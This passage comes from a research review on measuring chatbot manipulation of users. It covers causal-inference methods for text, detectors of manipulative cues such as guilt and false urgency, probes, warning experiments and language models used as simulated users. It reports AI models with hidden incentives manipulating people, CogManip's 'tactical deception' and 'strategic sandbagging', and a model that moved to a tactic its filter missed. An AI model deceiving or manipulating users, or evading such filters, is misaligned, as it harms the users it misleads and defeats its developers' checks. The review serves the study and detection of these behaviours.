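*Text-Transport* (2023) aims to estimate the natural effect of a property, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it and is 9 pence here. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) aim to estimate the effect of the property alone, which is 4 pence. To do this, researchers have to account for all the other language in the message, and Lin and colleagues found that doing so poorly can bias the estimate. A regulator might care about the natural effect of guilt-tripping messages, but applying a definition that treats guilt itself as the manipulative element requires the isolated effect.

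Egami and colleagues set out four conditions for a valid estimate. The last column gives ways in which each could fail.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stable treatment | A reader's response depends only on her own text, and the property has no hidden versions | "Guilt appeal" covers both a fair reminder and a threat to end a friendship |
| Random assignment | Chance decides who reads which text | A chatbot adapts its message to the user |
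| Overlap | Every combination of other properties can occur with and without the one under study | Guilt appeals always name a child, and other messages never do |
| Sufficiency | Texts with the same codes get the same response on average | Two biographies mention military service, but one adds a dishonourable discharge |

To study one property of a message, researchers often adjust for everything else in it by using a language model's internal representation of the message, which is a long list of numbers. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) points out that these numbers may also encode whether the message has the property. If they do, overlap fails because messages with the property never resemble messages without it, and researchers have nothing to compare.

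Neubrander and colleagues proved a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting from the representation whether a message has the property. For any α between 0 and ½, at most a fraction R/α of messages have a probability between α and 1 − α of having the property. For example, if R is 1%, at most 10% of messages have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

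Neubrander and colleagues propose hiding the words that define a property before the model learns its representation. In a study of positive and negative reviews, these would be words such as "loved" and "hated". They say the method also works for properties like politeness, if researchers can identify and remove the cues. It is harder to apply to Klenk's example, "You promised to give it to me!", because none of its words is specific to guilt.

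Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, have a language model write or repeat the texts. They then train a network to extract from the model's representation a short summary of whatever predicts readers' responses apart from the property being studied. Their key assumption, separability, is that someone could change that property without changing anything else that affects the reader. For example, a researcher could add a military career to a candidate's biography and keep the education and family details the same.

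By contrast, Nakamura and Imai explain that changing a passage's ideological orientation also changes its rhetoric, framing and content, so researchers can't hold these fixed and they become part of the treatment. Manipulativeness seems closer to ideological orientation than to military service. A writer can delete a guilt appeal, but making a whole message non-manipulative may require changing its framing, emphasis and content together. A study would then estimate the effect of the whole rewrite.

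*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) defines the treatment as rewriting a text, for example to express more anger, while keeping everything else the same. That makes the intervention clear, but Imai and Nakamura warn that a language model told to change one concept may also change others that usually occur with it.

### Intended and perceived properties

These methods also have to specify who decides whether a message has the property. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, distinguish what the writer intends from what the reader perceives. Because readers respond to what they perceive, the effect of the writer's choice can be estimated only if intention and perception agree. This is plausible for product reviews, where the writer also gives a star rating, but less so for "most people in your position choose this",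 which a speaker may intend as information and a listener may perceive as pressure.

In practice, researchers usually observe neither and rely on a classifier's labels. Pryzant and colleagues showed that labelling errors shrink the estimated effect. Suppose the true effect is 10 points, 10% of the messages the classifier flags lack the property, and 10% of the others have it. If the error rates and the effect are the same for every kind of message, the estimate will be 10 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 8 points. As long as the classifier is better than chance and the property always pushes responses in the same direction, errors can't reverse the sign. But a guilt appeal may raise donations in one message and cause resentment in another, so the second condition may not hold.

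Imai and Nakamura suggest estimating the effect of a perceived property by using the actual wording as an "instrument", something that changes the perception without otherwise affecting the response. For example, adding "most people choose this" might make 60 more readers in every 100 feel pressured and 6 more accept an offer. If the sentence affects acceptance only through pressure, feeling pressured raises acceptance by 6/0.6 = 10 percentage points among the readers whose perception the sentence changed. But readers also learn from the sentence what other people do, which may be a good reason to accept. The calculation would then attribute the effect of that information to pressure.

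Random assignment is harder in conversation because each of the chatbot's messages depends on what the user has said. Researchers could have the chatbot draft two replies at a chosen point, one with a caveat about an unsponsored book and one without, and send one at random. This would show how much caveats change people's choices on average, but whether a particular caveat was fair would still depend on the book.

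## Detecting rhetoric that exploits biases

Salvi and colleagues coded book descriptions for sales strategies after their experiment had finished. A developer who wants to screen a chatbot before release needs a program to do this for any conversation. Researchers usually start by listing and defining techniques that they believe exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning. They then ask people to label which techniques appear in a sample of messages, and use the labels to train a classifier or to test a language model acting as a judge.

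For example, people might label the message "Only two places are left, so decide tonight" as false urgency. A classifier learns which features of a text go with that label. A judge takes the definition, the message and perhaps a few labelled examples as input, and outputs whether the message fits the definition. Precision and recall measure how well either one works. Precision is the share of flagged messages that contain the technique, and recall is the share of messages containing the technique that the program flags.

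### Three lists of techniques

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses eight manipulative cues, which Google DeepMind chose with advice from experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of manipulation by language models, lists 15 strategies. *The Hidden Puppet Master* has a list of 17 tactics called PUPPET. The table matches similar entries. Google DeepMind's definitions name no biases, so the last column gives a common psychological explanation for why each technique might work.

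| Technique | Google DeepMind | CogManip | PUPPET | Weakness it might exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Appeals to fear | Emotional blackmail | Fear or threat | Giving vivid dangers too much weight |
| Guilt | Appeals to guilt | Emotional blackmail | Guilt | Acting to relieve an unpleasant feeling |
| Deadlines and shortages | False urgency or scarcity | False urgency | Scarcity | Overvaluing what is scarce |
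| What others do | Social conformity pressure | – | Bandwagon, peer threat | Conformity |
| Us and them | Othering and maligning | – | In-group appeal | Favouring one's own group |
| Self-doubt | Doubt in the user's perception | Fact denial, perspectival subversion | Gaslighting | Giving way to a confident speaker |
| Distrust of other sources | Doubt in the environment | Dependency | – | Relying on a single source |
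| Rewards | False promises | Feint and bait | – | Wishful thinking |
| Praise and agreement | – | Two kinds of sycophancy | Flattery | Confirmation bias, trusting people one likes |
| Expertise | – | Authority faking | Authority, prestige transfer | Deference to authority |
| Wording and presets | – | – | Framing, defaults | Framing effect, staying with the preset option |
| A small first request | – | – | Foot in the door | Wanting to be consistent |

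The other six CogManip strategies, such as making up facts and bluffing, are mostly forms of deception. They can work on anyone who lacks the facts, so they don't need to exploit a bias.

A judge can find only the cues on its list. Google DeepMind's list has no cue for flattery, so its judge has no label for the constant agreement that misled half the naive users in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. It also has no cue for framing, so it doesn't cover the surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate. PUPPET does include framing, but the surgeon has to phrase the figure one way or the other, and there would be as much reason for a detector to flag "10% fatality" as "90% survival".

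Yue and colleagues connect biases to situations more than to individual techniques. Among their five settings, they chose shopping advice because how options are presented can change what people choose, and emotional support because people can form one-sided attachments to a person or thing.

Several definitions also depend on facts that may not appear in the conversation. Google DeepMind defines an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or inventing one, and a false promise as offering something the speaker can't deliver. A judge needs information about how dangerous a lump is to determine whether "see a doctor about that lump this week" is an appeal to fear.

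### How often models use the cues

In Google DeepMind's experiments, the judge checked every response in the public policy conversations, the only subject on which the researchers had validated it. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the model had a hidden goal but no such instructions. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

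Each participant saw at least five responses, so many people in both conditions would have seen a cue. If cues were spread at random, the chance of seeing at least one cue across five responses would be 84% with the instructions and 37% without them.

The 8.8% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use either, since the model was still trying to persuade people. Google DeepMind also generated conversations with simulated participants, including some in which the model's task was only to help the participant decide. The judge found cues in 1.9% of those responses. In the other two conditions, the rates with simulated participants were 64.5% and 22.3%, much higher than with real ones.

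CogManip tests 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user in conversations of four exchanges. GPT-4o also scores the model's use of each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Four models averaged more than 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it ranked above three of them on a general leaderboard, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily manipulate more.

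These totals are better for comparing models than for estimating how much any of them manipulates. The instructions give each model a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses, and require it to write down before every reply how it will reach the target. The judge reads this private reasoning and is instructed to score any strategy that the model plans there and then carries out, however slightly, so even one extra sentence of sympathy can count. It is also instructed not to give zeros lightly.

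Reading the model's reasoning lets the judge look for intent, which a text detector can't do. Two of the three most common strategies depend on intent. In "tactical deception", the model claims to share the user's goal while pursuing another. In "strategic sandbagging", it pretends to be neutral or unsure while steering the user toward a conclusion it has already chosen. A user who saw only the replies might find nothing wrong.

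Yue and colleagues also told two of the models to put objective information and the user's autonomy first. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored 1.41 points lower for creating dependence and 1.03 lower for emotional blackmail, but higher for both strategies that conceal its aim.

### Whether people agree on the labels

Google DeepMind's judge had an accuracy of 94.8%, a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 93.8% on a set of clear examples labelled by two to five outside professors.

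The researchers then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, leaving out obvious negatives. Two people labelled each response. Against their labels, the judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its precision to 69.9%. These figures understate how well the judge does on ordinary text, because most cases in the set were difficult. Even if three in ten of its flags were wrong in both conditions, the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% would mostly remain.

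A greater difficulty is that people disagree about the right answer. The table lists several measurements of agreement, on scales where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which tested a classifier before building a warning system. Another comes from *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), which sorted persuasive messages into appeals to logic, emotion and credibility.

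| Study | Who labelled the messages | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Two trained annotators | 0.47 |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Two of the researchers | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | A language model and the researchers | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Jaipersaud and colleagues | GPT-4 and a person | 0.33 |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | The judge and experts, on hard cases | 0.15 |
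| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Laypeople and experts, on hard cases | −0.05 |

Google DeepMind takes the last two rows as a sign that its judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do. But 0.15 is close to chance, and the experts labelled few responses. For CogManip, 14 annotators scored 1,680 conversations, and their totals correlated at 0.46 with the judge's after adjustment for each annotator's scoring habits. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the annotators' scores.

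### Do the cues track belief change?

In Google DeepMind's public policy experiments, the extra cues brought no significant change in beliefs or behaviour, but this doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Among people who initially opposed the model's goal, about 49% switched sides with the instructions and 46% without them. Given the group sizes, the true switching rate could be anywhere from about 3 points lower to 9 points higher with the instructions.

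Google DeepMind also compared conversations with and without a particular cue. People changed their beliefs in the model's favour less often when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of comparisons, and they revised them after finding an error in their data filtering.

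The cues may not have caused these differences, since a model might appeal to guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments.

The PUPPET study tested detectors more directly. In it, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for advice on an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

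In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. These four differed in whether the incentive was harmful, such as selling risky investments, or meant to benefit the user, and in whether the model had the user's personal profile. The other two had no hidden incentive.

The harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move toward the harmful belief. Across all conditions, ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, counting changes in either direction.

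The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation, using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Correlations between the scores and the size of the belief change were mostly between −0.05 and 0.04. The only significant correlation, 0.14, was for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which doesn't measure any particular tactic.

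This comparison put the detectors at a disadvantage because it ignored the direction of the change. Suppose the model tries to raise two people's ratings from 50. One person's rating rises to 70, but the other person sees through the attempt and drops to 30. Both count as a change of 20 points, so even a detector that identified successful manipulation perfectly might correlate poorly with this measure.

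In the PUPPET study, four language models also predicted each person's final rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, much more strongly than the detectors' scores did. Adding the participants' personal profiles made no consistent difference. Predictions were best when the chatbot had used a profile to pursue a harmful incentive (GPT-4o reached 0.54) and worst when it had used one to pursue a beneficial incentive (0.18 to 0.34).

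A correlation of 0.46 still leaves large errors. Guessing the average change in belief for everyone would give a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of those changes. GPT-4o's typical error, measured the same way, was 20 points. The predictors also saw each person's initial rating, which the detectors were not designed to use. Even without the conversation, that rating helps predict the change because it limits how far someone can move in each direction. Comparing these results with predictions based on the rating alone would show how much the text adds.

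Yue and colleagues report a far stronger relationship. The judge rated how well each simulated user kept an independent view, and this resistance score had a correlation of −0.89 with the manipulation score. But the same judge gave both scores after reading the same conversation, so judging a conversation manipulative could easily have lowered its resistance score. The simulated users also had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted one of their weaknesses. Finally, the correlation uses 65 averages, one for each model in each setting, which hide the variation between individual conversations.

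### Reading persuasion from inside a model

A detector can also use a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads or writes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the text, the probe calculates

P(each label | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1. The probe is cheap to run when the activations already exist, so a developer could check every message as a chatbot writes it.

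Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes on a small Llama model with about 100 artificial conversations for each label. They built one to detect whether persuasion succeeded, one to identify which of the three kinds of appeal was used, and five to estimate the listener's personality traits. They tested the probes on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, and on persuasive dialogues written by language models.

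The success probe was most accurate around the middle of the human conversations, where people usually said whether they would donate. In the artificial dialogues it was most accurate near the end, where the decision usually came. The probe seems to detect agreement once the listener expresses it, which makes it more useful for finding where someone gave way than for warning them beforehand. It could also misclassify politeness as agreement. In one conversation where the listener had refused, the estimated chance of success rose again when the two people said goodbye.

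The probe for kinds of appeal is harder to judge. Because human and machine labels agreed so poorly, Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the probe's output with that of a GPT-4.1 model rather than with human labels. The probe matched GPT-4.1 more closely than direct questioning of the small Llama model did, but the probe and GPT-4.1 could share the same mistakes. The three categories of appeal also don't separate manipulation from honest persuasion, since a doctor who cites her training and a fraudster who cites an invented degree both appeal to credibility.

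The personality probes gave mixed results, but predictions of low agreeableness or high neuroticism made early in a conversation helped identify people who would refuse to donate. A detector that included such traits would have at least a rudimentary model of the person, which a list of cues lacks.

### Telling people while it happens

If manipulation depends on people not noticing it, pointing it out should weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this with 488 Americans, who asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot, a Gemini model, had a harmful hidden aim and could choose from the 17 PUPPET tactics.

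After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked any reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could open a tagged reply to see the phrase highlighted, the tactic named, and an explanation of how it might influence them and what hidden incentive it might serve.

Participants moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them. Adjusted for conversation topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

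This happened even when people did not confront the chatbot. Of the 1,927 messages from participants who received disclosures, 40.5% offered no resistance, 28.4% argued with the content of the chatbot's claims, and only 4.6% challenged its motives. Participants also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable, but their intention to follow its advice fell less.

The experiment doesn't establish that naming the tactics made the difference. The disclosures also included a general warning and revealed the hidden incentives, and no group received only one of these. Someone who learns that an adviser has a hidden incentive to sell risky investments has good reason to discount all of its advice, including arguments that use none of the tactics. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist.

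Warnings were less effective in Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories and in the bookshop experiment. Neither warning told people which sentences to distrust, but the conversations differed in so many other ways that this may not be the reason.

The disclosures also relied on information that a real warning system wouldn't have. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic it had chosen, and the interface displayed that record. The researchers had first tried classifying the text with a language model, but its labels barely agreed with their own. A system that flagged honest advice as often as manipulation might just teach people to distrust chatbots, and the experiment couldn't test this because it included no honest chatbot.

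### What a weak correlation can mean

Errors in the labels could hide a real relationship between a tactic and belief change. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, and a detector's labels correlate at 0.7 with the tactic's actual presence. If the errors are unrelated to belief change, the observed correlation will be about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With 1,035 participants, any correlation above about 0.06 would be statistically significant, so the PUPPET study would very probably have detected a correlation of 0.21. If the labels correlate at only 0.1 with the tactic's presence, the observed correlation drops to 0.03. Labeling errors can therefore explain the near-zero results only if the detectors were roughly as poor as the classifier that the DISARM researchers rejected.

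Another explanation is that the listed techniques aren't the main way chatbots persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded most effectively by giving a lot of information. In the bookshop, the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice was a caveat about another book, which matches none of Google DeepMind's eight cues. A developer who trained a model to avoid those cues might produce one that sounds more respectful but is just as persuasive, much as the booking model switched to a tactic its filter often missed.

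In Google DeepMind's experiments, appeals to guilt could also have won over some people and annoyed as many others, so that the effects cancelled out. That is less likely to explain the PUPPET result, because that study counted changes in both directions.

Manipulation may be wrong even when it fails. Google DeepMind distinguishes process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to get around a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. On this view, a chatbot that tries to frighten a user out of thinking clearly wrongs her even if she ignores it, so how often it uses manipulative cues matters whether or not that rate predicts belief change.

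Other definitions leave out failed attempts. Kenton and colleagues count an attempt as manipulation only if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, so a guilt trip that the user ignores doesn't qualify. Outcomes also matter under the European Union's AI Act, which bans techniques that exploit people's vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator applying that rule would need evidence linking cues to harm, which the studies so far don't provide.

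Even for process harm, someone has to show that a cue bypasses a person's reasoning. This is fairly easy with the surgeon's two phrases, because any difference in patients' choices must come from the wording. An appeal to guilt is harder to test because it usually contains information too. "Your sister waited an hour for you" may make someone feel guilty, but it also states how long she waited.

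## Language models as stand-ins for the human user

To find out whether "Your sister waited an hour for you" works through guilt or through information, a researcher would want to compare the same person's responses to that sentence and to a more neutral one. A real person can't forget the first sentence before hearing the second, but the researcher can restart a language model playing that person from the same point as many times as needed.

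A language model simulating the user can also respond to any sentence, unlike the human models in the earlier definitions. Carroll and colleagues' model of a recommender's user requires every item to be represented as a list of numbers, and the model of the naive house buyer requires every utterance to be coded as facts asserted, denied or omitted. The simulated user can respond to the words as written, including their tone and order.

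### Where a simulated user would fit

In a formal definition, a simulated user could supply the transition function, the rule that turns an utterance into a new state of mind. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, wrote such a rule to generate training conversations for assistants. Let *p* be a description of the user, *H* the conversation so far and sₜ the user's state at turn *t*. At each turn, a language model draws a new state and then a message mₜ:

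sₜ ~ π_state(· | *p*, sₜ₋₁, *H*), then mₜ ~ π_user(· | *p*, sₜ, *H*).

The state is a written record with entries that change slowly, such as the user's values, entries that change quickly, such as mood, and entries for unresolved goals and trust. Because *H* includes the assistant's last reply, a frightening reply can change the next state. This works like the transition rule in a Markov decision process, except that the probabilities come from a language model and are not written down.

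A simulated user could also supply the reward by rating replies, as in Williams and colleagues' training experiments. A researcher could also use it to get a baseline, by rerunning a conversation from the same point with a plainer message in place of the chatbot's actual one. The researcher would then treat the difference in the simulated user's final belief between the two runs as the effect of the actual message.

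All three uses assume that the simulated user responds as a real one would, and several research groups tested this in 2026.

### Predicting changes of mind

The closest comparison comes from Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They showed 391 British adults three Reddit comments on each of three subjects: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated a statement on each subject before and after reading, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Six language models then simulated each participant by predicting their second rating from the same comments, their first rating, their familiarity with the subject, and their demographic and personality details.

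| Model | Average of person's rating minus prediction | Average size of error | Agreement on which comments were convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In the first column of numbers, overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Only Llama was significantly biased in one direction. But GPT-5 Mini, which had the smallest average difference, was still wrong by about 0.8 of a point for a typical person. The last column compares how the model and the person ranked the three comments, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse and 0 no relation. No model could predict which comments a given person would find convincing.

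The models also mispredicted how people changed their ratings. People often kept their first rating, and those who changed it tended to move further than the models predicted. The models predicted changes too often, and most put too many people at the neutral midpoint.

The models produced these results when they were given the person's real starting view. When they had to predict it from the person's other details, all six got the distribution of views wrong, and their predictions of the second rating became significantly biased. Pohl and colleagues tested three models further and found that removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

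In a long conversation, the simulator has to supply the starting view for every turn after the first, so each error carries into the next prediction. Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift". They tested only one step, so they did not measure how fast the errors would grow.

Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income." People's support for basic income fell by similar amounts with either wording, 0.43 and 0.36 points. In Gemini's simulations, support fell by 0.54 points when the statement favoured basic income but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. Anyone applying a definition of manipulation that relied on this simulator would find a framing effect that the real participants didn't show.

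Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, repeated an earlier experiment on social influence with language models in place of the participants. In the original experiment, people rated a statement about immigration or oil, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. Twelve models used the demographic and personality details of 341 of these people to play them through three rounds each, for 1,023 cases in total.

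The models again guessed starting beliefs badly. The best correlation with the real person's belief was 0.31. Models that reason before answering most often chose "strongly disagree", while most of the others favoured the midpoint.

Most of the models were also more conformist than people. Proma and colleagues correlated the change in each rating with the gap between the original rating and the average of the ratings shown. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and averaged 0.47 among models without a reasoning step. The models had invented their starting beliefs for these comparisons, which may have affected how much they changed their ratings. All twelve were open models, and most were small, so stronger models might imitate people better.

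Arguments that change people's minds don't reliably persuade language models playing those people. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took 3,016 pairs of replies, one credited and one not, and had eight models judge each reply while playing the original poster. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

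Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of the real posters but 24% of the simulated ones on average. The human figure is rough because it comes from only about 60 replies. Several kinds of reply that included an appeal to credibility worked better on the models than on people.

The errors depended heavily on the point of view in the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, 38% of its judgements wrongly accepted a reply and 8% wrongly rejected one. When it instead predicted what the poster would do, 9% wrongly accepted a reply and 38% wrongly rejected one. A researcher could therefore make the same person seem more gullible or more stubborn than they are by changing the prompt's point of view.

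### Pushing back

Manipulation also depends on whether the user resists. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies in 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI assistants. In each conversation, the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The simulator, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read the same conversation and wrote the user's next message.

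Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The simulated users pushed back after 27.1% of each. Their pushback depended more on whether another language model judged the assistant to be right.

| What the assistant did | Assistant's position | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
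| Challenged the user | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's view | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but the simulated user explained why the argument was wrong, even though it was supposed to treat the argument as its own.

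This error could make sycophancy look harmless. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a user became certain of a falsehood because the chatbot kept agreeing with her. A simulated user who corrects her own false beliefs would probably not become certain of it.

The size of the difference in pushback is less certain. The simulated users often answered a challenge with "I meant …", which didn't count as pushback, but about half of these replies insisted on the original request. Counting those would shrink the gap between real and simulated users' sensitivity to challenges from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8. Language models also did the labelling, and when Huang tried two other judges, one gave a gap in the same direction and the other gave almost none.

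Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, but they pushed back far too often, after up to 50% of challenges. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies didn't make it more sensitive to challenges. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, brought the difference between its responses to challenges and endorsements close to that of real users. However, the model still disputed about half of the challenges that the judge considered incorrect.

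### How simulated users change the chatbot

A chatbot responds to the user, so an unrealistic simulated user can also change how much the chatbot manipulates. In Google DeepMind's public policy conversations, manipulative cues were more than twice as common with simulated participants as with real ones, whether or not the model had instructions to manipulate.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* attributes the difference to how simulated participants behave. Their instructions set how much they knew and resisted. The researchers told some to accept the chatbot's advice because they lacked knowledge, and others to challenge it throughout. Those challenges may have led the chatbot to apply more pressure. But the researchers could also instruct the chatbot to act more adversarially when no real person would read its messages, so the simulated participants may not explain the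 whole difference.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a more closely matched comparison. In it, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four versions of a chatbot, and GPT-4o then played each person in the same experiment. On a scale from 1 to 10, the simulated users averaged 3.4 for sycophancy toward the chatbot, compared with 1.2 for the real users. The chatbots were also 0.4 points more sycophantic with the simulated users.

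With real people, more sycophancy from either the user or the chatbot predicted more from the other at the next turn, but with simulated users, more sycophancy from the user predicted less from the chatbot. A test with simulated users could therefore miss mutual flattery that would escalate with real ones.

### Running the same person twice

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that restarting a simulated user from the same point may not show what that user would have done otherwise, because the second run may simulate a different person. A prompt such as "a 30-year-old teacher" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from whatever it reads, including the message under test.

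Suppose half of all 30-year-old teachers are trusting and donate to a charity with probability 0.6, and the other half are wary and donate with probability 0.2. Suppose also that a guilt appeal has no effect on either group. In a real experiment with random assignment, 40% would donate with or without the appeal. But the appeal may make a language model more likely to simulate a wary teacher, because wary people are more common in the pushy conversations in its training data. If it simulates a wary teacher 75% of the time, the donation rate with the appeal is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 30%, so the appeal seems to reduce donations by 10 percentage points.

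Let *A* be the message, *L* the description in the prompt, *X* the person's full set of traits and *Y* the response. A real experiment averages responses over P(X | L), which is the same for both messages, whereas the simulation averages them over P(X | A, L), which can change with the message.

To check whether two messages are being tested on the same simulated population, Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated users about something a message can't change, such as their race. If the answers differ between the two messages by more than chance, the population has changed. They found such shifts in several major families of models.

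One way to reduce the bias was to ask the simulated users for further traits, pick one of the answers at random, and add it to the description used with both messages. This helped when the traits were relevant to the message and the response, but less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse. For manipulation, the most relevant trait may be how easily someone gives in to guilt, and a researcher who writes that into the prompt assumes part of the answer.

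### Right on average, wrong about the victims

Simulated users can still match real users on average. Kirk and colleagues had both groups rank the four chatbots. The overall strength of preference for each chatbot correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 between the groups, depending on whether the simulated users held their own conversations or read those of the real users.

The language models were much worse at predicting individuals. When they held their own conversations, their favourite matched the real person's 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When they read the person's actual conversations, their favourite matched 40% of the time. People's own top-rated and top-ranked choices were the same 69% of the time.

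Kirk and colleagues also found that the simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first chatbot listed in the prompt as the best in 45% of trials, and the last in only 7%. Because the order was random, its effect mostly averaged out.

Errors about individuals matter more when measuring manipulation than when measuring popularity. Suppose a chatbot moves 20 of its 1,000 users by 50 points toward a harmful belief and doesn't affect the rest. The average change is 1 point. A simulator in which all 1,000 users move by 1 point matches that average exactly but has none of the large shifts that harmed the 20 users. The frequent, small changes that Pohl and colleagues observed are errors in this direction.

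The problem may be worst where users are most vulnerable. In Kirk and colleagues' study, real people's conversations varied most when the subject was emotional wellbeing, but simulated users' conversations on that subject were all much alike.

A simulator also has to make the mistakes that manipulation exploits. If it treats "90% survival" and "10% fatality" as the same fact, as the perfect reasoner of classical economics would, it will show no effect of the surgeon's wording. In a review of simulated experiments, *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note that language models often follow theories of rational choice more closely than people do.

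Simulators can also show weaknesses that people don't have. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 psychology and management studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model. Because simulators can both miss real effects and produce false ones, no simple adjustment would correct them.

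A researcher could instruct the model to play a gullible or lonely person. Williams and colleagues did something like this with their gameable users, and the simulated users in CogManip had instructions to waver. But the researcher then decides how vulnerable the person is and to what, so the prompt is again an explicit human model and is harder to inspect than an equation.

### When similar models play every part

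Some tests use language models as the manipulator, the victim and the judge. In CogManip, GPT-4o both played the user and scored the manipulation. If the models share an error about what persuades people, every part of the test will seem to confirm it.

Suppose all three models underestimate how well emotional appeals work, as the simulated posters on ChangeMyView seemed to. A manipulator trained on the simulated victim's reactions will learn to avoid them because they rarely work on that victim. If it uses one, the victim will usually resist, and the judge will rate that resistance as plausible. The test could then classify the appeal as harmless even if it worked on four real people in ten.

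Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues found that models from several companies agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

The choice of judge can even change what researchers conclude about the real users. Huang's main judge of whether the assistant was right came from the same model family as the simulator. Its labels showed only a small difference between how often real users pushed back against incorrect challenges and against correct ones. With labels from Claude Opus 5.5, real users pushed back against 27% of incorrect challenges and 14% of correct ones. The simulator still pushed back about twice as often against incorrect challenges.

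Measurements from real people at any stage would help expose a shared error. In the PUPPET study, for example, language models predicted belief change from the text of a conversation, and participants provided the ratings used to test those predictions.

### Training on mental states

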